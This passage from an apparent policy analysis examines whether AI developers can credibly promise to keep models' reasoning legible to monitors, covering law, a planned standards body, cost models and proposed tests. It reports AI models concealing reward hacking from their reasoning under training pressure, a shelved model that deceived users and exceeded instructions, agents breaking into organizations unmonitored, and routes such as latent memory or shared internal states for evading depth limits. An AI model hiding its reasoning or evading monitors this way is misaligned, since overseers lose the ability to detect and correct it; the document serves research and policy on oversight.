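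Even a successful case may cost a company little at first, because the FTC usually can't fine it for a first deception of this kind and instead obtains an order telling it to stop. Breaking that order is much more serious. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

Investors may now have a stronger claim than customers. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over false statements that affected the share price, without waiting for a government agency to act. Unlike the FTC, they usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague assurances, such as a commitment to safety, and to take specific factual claims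 more seriously.

All these laws punish a company for saying something false, not for building a model that people can't monitor. A developer can comply by announcing that it has abandoned its promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Lawyers worried about deception cases will also advise companies to make their promises vaguer.

### The standards body that AI companies are planning

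In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed making such promises more uniform through an American standards body modeled on FINRA. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for federal oversight of the body, independent experts on its board and funding mostly from industry. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

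In the proposal, Hassabis suggests that tests of AI agents could ensure that developers follow good practice, such as having models write readable text that lets people understand their reasoning. If the tests became compulsory, a company might have to keep its models' reasoning readable in order to sell them. The wording would need to be more precise, though, because a model could write a few readable sentences and do most of its reasoning elsewhere.

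According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for something stronger, a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. For a few weeks the government seemed interested in the milder plan. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, and Fortune reported that the SEC would supervise the new body.

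OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies now planned to proceed without government oversight because a draft executive order had not won enough support within the administration. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had announced what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

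Without a statute, the new body would lack the three powers that make FINRA effective. Membership would be voluntary, and at least one important company might stay out. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea. If a developer outside the body adopted latent reasoning while the members held back, the members would have to drop their standard or risk losing customers.

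Industry money could also influence the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that companies pay for shared testing equipment while neutral funders pay for deciding what counts as safe. If standards for legible reasoning were funded this way, a developer that wanted to loop its model's layers would not be paying the people who set the limit on loops.

The body could still help by agreeing on one test of monitorability, so that outsiders could compare companies, and by training auditors. Congress could later make an existing standard compulsory, as it did for the electric grid. Until then, the plan resembles Responsible Care, though its experts are better. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems, but that companies also need an obligation to fix them.

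### Whether rivals may agree to avoid a technique

A standard that kept developers from using an efficient design might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing automatically, but they judge most other agreements by weighing the harms and benefits to competition. A pact against latent reasoning would keep cheaper or better models off the market, so a customer or an excluded rival could plausibly challenge it.

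Developers couldn't defend the pact just by arguing that it made AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price for projects, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that Congress had decided in favor of competition and that an industry could not overrule that decision because it thought competition was unsafe.

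Governments have also pursued companies for agreeing not to use a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers withheld technology that would have reduced harm, while AI developers would be withholding a technology that might increase it. That difference would matter to a prosecutor deciding whether to sue, but it wouldn't by itself make the developers' agreement lawful.

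Courts are more tolerant of safety standards developed through an open and balanced process than of standards that companies have manipulated. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code, and the Supreme Court let the verdict against them stand. A standards body run by three leading AI companies would face the same suspicion if its rules happened to exclude a smaller competitor's cheaper design.

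An agreement that a monitor must be able to catch a certain share of misbehavior would therefore be easier to defend under antitrust law than a ban on latent reasoning, because each developer could meet the standard with any architecture. Publishing a test and letting customers demand it would be safer still. Developers could also use an existing Justice Department procedure to ask whether it would object to their plan. Altman has said that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. That is plausible for sharing test methods, but less so for a promise to reject a profitable design.

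Government supervision offers much firmer protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise brokers' commissions, antitrust law did not apply to brokers who had fixed them, even though price fixing is normally among the clearest antitrust violations. If a federal agency with similar powers approved a standard for legible reasoning, developers could probably enforce it against one another without breaking antitrust law. The companies planning their own standards body have left government out, and so have given up both that protection and the power to make rivals join.

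## What legible reasoning costs and when a firm gains by giving it up

If nobody can make rivals join a pledge or punish them for leaving it, the pledge will last only if each developer finds it worth keeping. That depends mainly on the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up to keep its models' reasoning legible. It may have to pay for longer text, reject a more efficient architecture, or avoid a training method that would improve its product. Delaney and colleagues warn that models that don't reason in human language might perform about as well for less money, so a developer that avoided them could lose out to one that didn't.

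### Paying for longer reasoning

The cost of generating text is the easiest to measure. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's monitorability tests, found that a monitor generally catches more when a model writes more. It also found that a small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large one that reasons briefly, and is much easier to monitor. Switching to the small model carries what the paper calls a monitorability tax, which is a slight loss of capability and a higher computing bill.

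Suppose a model with 300 billion parameters solves a task in 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters needs 6,000. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The smaller model uses a third as much computing per token but writes six times as many tokens, so it uses twice as much computing for the task.

A company doesn't have to pay this cost everywhere, because Guan and colleagues note that the length of a model's reasoning is "currently a deployment choice". It could use the small model for an agent that moves money and the large one for a chatbot that suggests recipes. In a preliminary test, Guan and colleagues also asked models follow-up questions about their work and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies, which improved monitoring substantially in many of the test settings. A company could ask such questions only in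 sessions that looked suspicious, to limit how much extra text it pays for.

Guan and colleagues tested models of GPT-5's generation, but longer reasoning seems to help with Astra too. The extra text is hardly worth generating, though, if the model leaves out the part that a monitor needs.

### Rejecting a more efficient design

The gain from latent reasoning depends on the task. Meta's researchers first tried COCONUT on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a set of grade-school math problems, the latent version solved 34 percent, while a version that wrote out its reasoning solved 43 percent but took about three times as many steps. On a logic puzzle that required planning, the latent version scored 97 percent and the written version 78 percent.

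GPT-2 is far too small for a leading developer to estimate from these results what it would save today. The developer would have to train large models of both kinds to find out, and it would then have a commercial reason to keep the answer secret. After the dispute over Astra began, TNW (2026) mentioned reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility into the model to make it more capable. If true, that would be direct evidence of a company trading legibility for capability, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

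Some researchers hope to eliminate the tax through model design. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes confining a model's dangerous abilities to separate modules, so that a monitor can see when the model uses them. Each token would pass through only some of the modules, which should make the model cheaper to run, but the model might need more parameters in total and its developer might have to label a lot of training data. The paper estimates the disadvantage of similar designs at the equivalent of a few percentage points in cost, but that estimate is not a measurement of the proposed design.

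Cutting computing costs by even a few percent saves a large developer a lot of money. A company that spent $1 billion a month on computing would save $20 million a month by adopting a design that was 2 percent cheaper.

### Leaving the reasoning text alone

OpenAI's rule against rewarding or punishing the reasoning text also has a downside, but there is some evidence that it is small. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any product, in which the model's reasoning was under direct pressure, and looked for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

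When the model cheated, it failed to mention it 11.2 percent of the time at the start of training and 36.4 percent by the end. Words connected with cheating became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. A developer that forgoes this kind of training therefore doesn't lose a way to stop cheating.

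A firm that follows the rule may give up other things, such as reasoning tidy enough to show customers. Measurements of what firms lose by following the rule are harder to find than measurements of what breaking it does to the reasoning. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language, which suggests that making reasoning readable reduces performance at least a little.

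A strict rule would also exclude the extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar developed to repair damaged reasoning. Even in models whose reasoning nobody had damaged, the stage made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe answers. Bakker and Anwar explain that such a repair could be worth more than a better monitor. A company can spend money on a smarter monitor if the current one misjudges clear evidence or the text is hard to understand, but no monitor can use reasoning to predict what a model will do if the reasoning contains no information about it. They caution that the gains might not survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

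### A tax that rises as models improve

OpenAI's November 2026 study suggests that the tax will grow. Pachocki and colleagues linked lower perplexity and some changes in architecture to better reasoning without text. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can give a model more control over what its chain of thought looks like.

The result for reinforcement learning is disappointing because earlier work had suggested the opposite. Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the leading models of 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI gave 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters, and none of the leading models complied more than 15.4 percent of the time. One small open model became more than ten times worse at following such instructions during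 reinforcement learning. If that pattern had held, ordinary training would have protected legible reasoning without extra measures. A developer can no longer count on that protection, although the later finding doesn't prove the earlier one wrong, since the small model trained on mathematics and a leading model trains on much more.

The perplexity result is a bigger problem for anyone drafting a pledge. A company can still sell a strong model if it refuses to loop the model's layers, but it can hardly refuse to lower perplexity, since that is much of the purpose of the first stage of training, and a model that predicts text better tends to be better at most other things. If scaling makes models harder to monitor, as Pachocki and colleagues conclude, a company trying to keep its models equally easy to monitor might have to give up more with each generation, at first by using extra computing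 and eventually by accepting less capability.

How much more is uncertain. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its work. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its reasoning than any current model did in October. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test did not exist yet. An older model should not be in the lead if control depended only on general capability, so some of the loss may come from training choices that a developer could reverse without making its models less capable.

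The trend also appears outside OpenAI's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate how much silent reasoning comes with each improvement. They would still need to know what the improvement was worth to the company.

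### When breaking a pledge pays

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how these costs could decide whether a pledge lasts. In it, several developers have pledged not to use latent reasoning, and one secretly breaks the pledge. It gains g a month for T months, until someone discovers the breach. The others then drop the pledge too, so the first developer loses its advantage. From then on it is worse off by h a month than if everyone had kept the pledge, perhaps because agents cause more accidents and customers trust them less.

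Money that arrives later counts for less. If a dollar next month is worth d dollars today, the two sides of the decision are

value of the gain = g × (1 − d^T) / (1 − d)

value of the later loss = h × d^T / (1 − d)

Keeping the pledge pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means that

g/h ≤ d^T / (1 − d^T)

For d = 0.97, the right-hand side is about 10.5 when T is 3. The developer would keep the pledge even if the monthly gain were ten times the later monthly loss, because the gain would last only three months. The limit falls to 2.3 when discovery takes a year and to 0.93 when it takes two.

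Suppose the new design would bring the developer $20 million a month and the collapse of the pledge would cost it $10 million a month, so g/h is 2. The developer keeps the pledge if it expects discovery within a year. If it expects discovery to take two years, it breaks the pledge, because the gain is worth $346 million today and the later loss is worth $160 million.

A penalty could make up the difference of about $185 million. The developer would pay it in two years, and a dollar paid then counts for only 48 cents today, so the penalty's expected value at the time of discovery would have to be about $385 million, or 38.5 times h. If the developer had only an even chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to be $770 million, probably far more than expulsion or bad publicity would cost.

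Discovering the breach a year earlier would achieve the same result with no penalty. For the developers in this example, paying for a few inspectors with access to internal models would be much cheaper than agreeing on a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The example assumes that rivals respond to a breach by abandoning the pledge. If they valued monitoring enough to honor the pledge anyway, the developer that cheated would keep its advantage, so the threat of abandonment would not deter cheating. A false leak could also lead rivals to abandon a pledge that everyone was keeping.

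### If the race may soon be over

The choice of d matters as much as the time to discovery. A monthly d of 0.97 makes a dollar a year from now worth 69 cents, which is impatient for an ordinary company. A company that discounted the future by about 10 percent a year would have a d of about 0.992. A developer that thought the race to build the most powerful AI would soon have a permanent winner would be less patient than either company. If it saw a 5 percent chance each month that the race would end, and ignored anything after that, its d would fall from 0.97 to 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92.

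| Developer's outlook | Highest g/h at which it keeps the pledge, discovery after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patience (d ≈ 0.992) | 41 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Impatient (d = 0.97) | 10.5 | 2.3 | 0.93 |
| Impatient, and expects the race to end soon (d ≈ 0.92) | 3.6 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

When the gain from cheating is twice the later loss, the patient developer keeps the pledge even if it could cheat for two years before being discovered, but the one that expects the race to end soon keeps it only if discovery would come within a few months. That expectation changes the developer's decision even if it is mistaken, and rivals who suspect the developer thinks this way have less reason to trust it.

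However, the same belief that the next few models could settle the race might lead a developer to the opposite conclusion, because losing track of what a model is planning could do the most harm just before the end. The last row of the table leaves this out because it includes nothing after the race is over. A company that feared winning with a model it couldn't control would add a large loss at that point.

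### Developers outside the pledge

A developer that never signed the pledge can make it harder for the others to keep. Suppose an outsider openly adopts latent reasoning and takes $5 million of business a month from the developer in the example. The developer could win that business back by adopting the same design, so breaking the pledge now gains it $25 million a month instead of $20 million. The later loss falls from $10 million to $5 million, because some of the harm has already happened. The ratio of gain to loss rises from 2 to 5. With d at 0.97 and discovery after a year, the limit is 2.3, so a developer that would have kept the pledge now breaks it.

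The leading Chinese developers are the most likely outsiders, since they took no part in the 2025 position paper or the White House accord. Many of them publish their models' weights, so customers anywhere can run the models themselves. A developer with less computing power than its rivals also has more to gain from a design that gets better results out of a small model.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese developers of open-weight models gave up legible reasoning before everyone else. Guan and colleagues tested two such models in 2025, a small DeepSeek model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Relative to how much they wrote, both were about as easy to monitor as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and easier than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had to leave out newer models from Anthropic and Google because those companies showed outsiders only a summary of the reasoning.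 The models in this comparison are now old, and a cheaper latent design could lead any developer to give up legible reasoning.

Publishing a model's weights also makes a change in its architecture easy to discover. Anyone who downloads the model can see how many layers it has and how many times it loops them. An open-weight developer that joined a pledge on architecture could therefore hide a breach only until it released the model, which makes T short and the pledge easier to sustain.

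Weights are much less helpful for checking how a developer trained the model. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews what open-weight developers have disclosed, and says the details of any direct pressure on the reasoning are unclear for one training recipe. The developer used separate training processes for agents and for models that solve math and multiple-choice problems, so the reasoning of agents, which can do more damage, may be quite different from the reasoning researchers usually study.

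A firm outside a pledge can break it up if it takes enough customers from the firms that made it. A bank that wants a record of what its AI agents did might not switch for a slightly lower price. But if the outsider's models were nearly as good and much cheaper, an agreement among the American companies alone probably wouldn't last long. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments prepare ways to verify an international agreement before anyone knows how much of a disadvantage legible reasoning will be.

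### What a developer loses when it can't read its own models

In the example so far, the developer that breaks the pledge loses nothing until someone finds out. In practice, it would lose the ability to read its own models' reasoning as soon as it switched. OpenAI's researchers say this loss would hurt. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorable chains of thought as an important part of the company's safety strategy. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases, the arguments it makes for why a system is safe enough to use.

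Suppose the developer in the example gets $6 million a month of value from reading its own models' reasoning. The gain from breaking the pledge falls from $20 million to $14 million, and the later loss rises from $10 million to $16 million. The ratio of gain to loss drops from 2 to about 0.88, just under the limit of 0.93 that applies when discovery takes two years, so the developer keeps the pledge even without a penalty.

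This is the best reason to expect that promises might last, and the agent incidents of 2026 probably made it stronger. But the value of readable reasoning to a company depends on what else it could use. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra is hard to monitor* that OpenAI currently has no promising backup plan, although it is investing in a combination of other methods. If those methods succeed, the company will lose less by giving up readable text. That would be fine for safety if the methods worked as well as readable text and outsiders could check them. But if the company only believed that they worked, it would be giving up readable text for a substitute that might fail.

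The company's need for legible reasoning also depends only on the losses it would bear itself. The $6 million in the example would leave out any damage its agents did to outsiders, unless victims could sue or a government made the company pay.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Companies do sometimes turn down money for the sake of safety. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

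OpenAI seems to have made a real sacrifice by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI deserves a fair bit of credit, and notes that it had recently paused developing other models over similar concerns. But Jackson objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

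The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a temporary setback when its tests show that a model behaves badly. The setback was limited, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to wait. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and the company announced the decision one day before it signed the White House accord.

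It is weaker evidence about legible reasoning, because at the beginning of the same month OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though its monitorability had fallen substantially. In September 2026, then, bad behavior was enough to stop a release but poor monitorability was not.

A promise to avoid latent reasoning would be harder to keep. The model a company turned down might pass its alignment tests, partly because nobody could read the reasoning that would have revealed its misalignment. The company also couldn't recover its loss by releasing a better-behaved version a few weeks later. It would have to go without the cheaper design for as long as the promise lasted, while the potential savings probably grew.

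## What exactly a company could promise, and how a breach would show

A company that gave up a cheaper design for years would want to know that its rivals were giving it up too. Whether anyone could find out depends partly on how the promise is worded. A company could promise not to use certain designs or training methods, to use only models that pass a monitorability test, or simply to publish evidence about how monitorable its models are.

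A useful promise makes clear what would count as breaking it and lets outsiders detect a breach, ideally before the company has finished building an expensive model. It should also be worded so that a company can't defeat its purpose while technically complying.

### A limit on depth

The clearest promise about design would be a limit on opaque serial depth, the number of sequential steps a model can compute without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these steps by breaking a model's arithmetic into operations that combine at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so they count as one step. For example, multiplying four pairs of numbers takes one step. Adding the four results takes two, because the model can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

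The worked example is a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and puts out one number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies all four results by weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output takes another multiplication and sum, which is 1 + 2 = 3 steps. The network's depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

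Suppose an engineer makes the network run its second layer twice before producing the output. The depth becomes 2 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 13, and with ten runs it would be 45. The looped network has as many weights as the original, so no one could detect the change from its size.

The same arithmetic works for a real model. In the smallest Gemma 3 model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues examined, 26 blocks of layers account for 4,442 of the 4,490 steps. The other 48 convert a token into numbers at the start and numbers into a token at the end. If Google looped the blocks, the depth would be

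depth = 48 + 4,442 × number of loops

Two loops would give 8,932 steps, slightly more than the 8,754 in an ordinary Gemma model with twelve times as many parameters. Twenty loops would give 88,888.

A company could check its compliance before training a model, because the calculation needs only the model's design. Google DeepMind has published a program that calculates an upper bound on depth from a model's code in a few seconds, while a person may need several hours for a new design. The program overestimates, giving 5,728 steps for the smallest model, compared with 4,490 by hand. A promise would have to name the method, because a company near its limit could otherwise switch from the program to a hand calculation and make the same model look about 22 percent shallower.

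A company could keep a promise to limit depth and still improve its models, because it can add parameters side by side without adding depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a design with 91 billion parameters that uses only about 11 billion of them for each token. The result was 4,096 steps, against 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, partly because the larger model had only 28 layers and Gemma had 48.

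Outsiders can't do the calculation without the code. In the dispute over Astra, they had only Pachocki's ratio to GPT-4, and a participant in the online discussion *What is neuralese?* objected that nobody outside the company had direct evidence for such claims. The same participant wondered whether depth was a fixed property of the model or a setting that OpenAI could change. If a company can raise the number of loops after training, its promise has to cover the highest setting the model can use. Otherwise, the model may run at a different depth from the one reported.

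### Ways around a depth limit

The result also depends on which parts of the computation count as readable. Suppose the smallest Gemma model took 1,000 latent steps before writing a word. Its depth would be about 4.5 million. But if the company said it had a tool that translated each step into words, it could count every step as readable, and the depth would fall back to roughly 4,500 without any change to the model.

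Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody has a precise definition of readability and that these decisions will require judgment. They suggest some checks, such as testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the supposedly readable part alone. Another is to replace that part with a paraphrase and let the model continue. If its performance falls, the model may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing can also lower performance. The safest promise would count only written text as readable until another method has passed such checks.

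A model with a lasting memory could get around a limit on hidden reasoning that covers only one answer. If the memory holds lists of numbers instead of text, the model can read an entry, work on it, store the result and return to it in its next task. Each task can add to the hidden reasoning behind an entry, so its depth has no upper bound.

Communication between agents is another gap. Redwood Research warns that agents could share parts of a transformer's internal record of the text it has read, and that this might add little to their depth. In the Hugging Face breach, such sharing could have left investigators with no messages to read.

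A low figure can be misleading even without any hidden channel. Some experimental models write a rough draft of a whole passage and revise it repeatedly. Each draft is readable, so the depth is low. But if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

A promise not to reward or punish the reasoning text is about as easy to write as a depth limit, but much harder for outsiders to check. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy scored 21 facts that a developer could disclose. They gave training pressure on the chain of thought the lowest possible score for outside verification, 1 out of 5, although they call it the best-documented cause of models hiding their reasoning. An evaluator inside the company can read what the graders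 received, but only after training has begun. The company could also technically keep the promise while heavily training the messages and tool calls that surround the reasoning.

### A test that every model must pass

Evan Hubinger would rather have companies promise the result they want. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, he writes that the most important argument in companies' risk reports is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. This currently depends heavily on models having to write out their plans. He thinks latent reasoning and training on the reasoning text are bad almost entirely because they could make sabotage easier to hide, so he wants companies to test directly whether models can hide it.

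In the kind of test he has in mind, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. It might have to repair a program while planting a way to break into it. A monitor about as capable as the model watches, using any tools the company uses in practice. Researchers also train the model to do well at the secret task because they want to know what it could do if it tried, so a model doesn't pass merely by declining to commit sabotage.

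A company whose model beat the monitor could not use that model, even internally. It could then build a better monitor or undo whatever had made the reasoning harder to read. Hubinger likes that this commitment would also work if written reasoning stopped being useful for monitoring, because companies would have to develop other methods before they could go on scaling.

He thinks the trickiest question is probably how much pressure to put on the model. Training it directly against the monitor might be reasonable now, but he thinks that would eventually be too severe a test. He would prefer to imitate whatever pressure to evade monitors the model had faced in its real training. He also suggests starting with a joint statement from the companies, or a call for legislation, instead of a full ban.

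Hubinger made the proposal in *evhub's Shortform*, a thread he opened on the forum LessWrong in 2022. The most detailed reply came from Mikita Balesni, who was second author on the 2025 position paper on monitorability. Balesni tentatively preferred the proposal to no commitment, but raised two objections.

One problem is that the company would run the test only after its staff had put great effort into a model they had several reasons to release. With every new model, they would argue about whether researchers had pushed it hard enough, whether the test resembled real use and whether an improved monitor was good enough. Redoing a training run is "incredibly expensive", so Balesni expects companies to settle for half measures, such as a little extra training that improves the score.

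The other objection is that a test covers only the few kinds of misbehavior researchers already know to look for. People reading a chain of thought can notice things nobody thought to test for. A company that relied on the test alone would therefore overestimate how safe its model was.

Astra's results show that whether a model passes could depend heavily on the choice of test. Monitors always noticed secret side tasks that required written reasoning, but they rarely caught deliberate wrong answers. The second result doesn't prove that Astra would fail Hubinger's test, because the monitor that missed the wrong answers saw only the reasoning text, and his would have more information. But OpenAI could have defended either a pass or a fail by choosing which tasks counted as sophisticated sabotage.

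A company could also take advantage of chance. Suppose a model passes if the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 sabotage attempts, and the monitor's true catch rate is 92 percent. The model should fail, but it will pass by luck about 18 percent of the time. If the company ran five versions of the test and reported the best result, the model would pass about 63 percent of the time. To prevent this, the promise would have to fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance, and an evaluator would have to see every run, including the failures.

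Hubinger answered the objection about timing. He thinks it is easier to get a new latent design removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring than to stop it before that evidence exists.

Balesni agreed that evidence helps, but doubted that it would arrive in time. A new design might not make the first model any harder to monitor, but only make later models improve faster at reasoning without text. Suppose an ordinary design and a latent design both start with models that can solve, without text, problems that take a person 4 minutes, and that this time doubles with each generation of the ordinary design and triples with each generation of the latent one.

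| Generation | Ordinary design | Latent design |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Second | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Third | 16 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Fourth | 32 minutes | 108 minutes |

A test of the first model would show nothing wrong, and the difference in the second generation might look like noise. By the fourth generation the difference would be obvious, but by then the company would have built its software and perhaps its computing plans around the latent design. Balesni therefore thinks it is best to argue about such designs before companies have invested much in them.

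OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 partly support both positions. Releasing GPT-6 Astra favors Balesni's, while shelving GPT-6.1 Astra favors Hubinger's by showing that evidence can stop the release of a finished model. But OpenAI had not promised a minimum monitorability score before either decision, and evidence might have more influence on a company that has already said what result it would accept. Balesni has the better argument on architecture, because a company can identify a looped or latent design in advance and will find it expensive to reverse. Hubinger's test is more useful when monitorability falls and nobody has traced the loss to a particular design or training method.

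Others in the thread disagreed about what a company could define. williawa liked the proposal because terms such as neuralese seemed too vague for binding rules, but pointed out that it would partly cap capability, since models get better at silent reasoning as they grow. Another commenter argued that companies could ban designs whose depth grows without limit, because these have a precise mathematical definition, even if companies couldn't define every way for text to become unreadable.

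Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, didn't see how a risk report could still rely on companies' monitoring when they had just failed to catch their own agents breaking into other organizations. One reason for the failure is that OpenAI's monitor was not running during the Hugging Face breach. A company could pass Hubinger's test with an excellent monitor and then use a cheaper one, or none, for much of its daily work. Davies and Bearman want companies to disclose important differences between the monitoring they test and the monitoring they use. A promise based on a test would have to go further and require the two to be the same.

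### A promise to publish evidence

Balesni also suggested a version with no pass mark. Companies would publish the monitorability of the models they use internally, and an outside body would check their methods and unredacted results. Staff would have less reason to fight over a score that couldn't block a model. Researchers could also include tests too unsettled to serve as a pass mark, such as whether auditors can find a bad aim that another team deliberately trained into a model.

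Redwood Research published a more detailed plan of this kind, by Ryan Greenblatt, Alek Westover and Lukas Finnveden, on September 10, 2026, nine days after the first report about Astra. The first of its three requests to companies is for regular, independently verified reports of opaque serial depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that customers never see. A company would then struggle to develop a latent design in secret for long, and it would lose less by abandoning the design at the prototype stage.

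Redwood thinks a verifier could do this without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures. Companies may find that easier to accept than opening their code. It is weaker than running Google DeepMind's program on the code, because it relies on an employee speaking up. But many engineers know roughly how a leading model works, and a company could hide a false figure only if all of them stayed silent. A company could reveal less to competitors by stating its depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, as long as it used the same method for both.

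Depth is a poor measure of gains that come from general capability, so Redwood suggests another measure. A company could track how much each change in design or training improves a model's results without a chain of thought, compared with its results overall. If past models gained half a point without written reasoning for every point they gained overall, and a new method adds two points without it for every point overall, the method has probably helped silent reasoning in particular, which would be a warning even if the depth hadn't changed.

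Under the second part of the plan, companies would share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design makes a leading model much deeper. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and report to the public, with redactions for trade secrets. Third, each company would publish a policy that identifies the designs it considers risky, the evidence it would need to judge such a design safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to reveal roughly how much of their research goes into risky designs, such as the share of computing power and staff. If that share rose from 2 percent to 30 percent, the company would be preparing for a change, regardless of its published policy.

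Davies and Bearman focus on what belongs in the documents that companies already publish with each model. In the version of their paper presented at a workshop in July, they asked for four measurements and for outside access to the chain of thought. In the November revision, which followed the news about Astra, they added details of the model's architecture to the request for access and counted the two as one indicator. Together with the four measurements, this makes five indicators, which correspond to conditions that monitoring depends on.

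| Indicator | What a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can read the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning matches the real basis of the answer, in several tests |
| Detection | The share of harmful behavior that gets past the monitor |
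| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

Reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, so researchers need several tests. They can add a hint to the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions it, alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model does worse.

Davies and Bearman then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four indicators. Typically they covered one kind of task, gave a summary instead of the raw data, or put the result in a research paper rather than the document released with the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the whole set is feasible, because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their results firmly support this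 only for uplift, since no developer fully reported any of the others. Uplift also scores lowest of the five on how easily outsiders can verify it.

The companies did disclose bad news. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging compared to past models" to monitor, though its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models. Counting OpenAI's report on Astra, all three leading American developers had warned of the problem within a few months. None of them had to stop developing or selling a model as a result.

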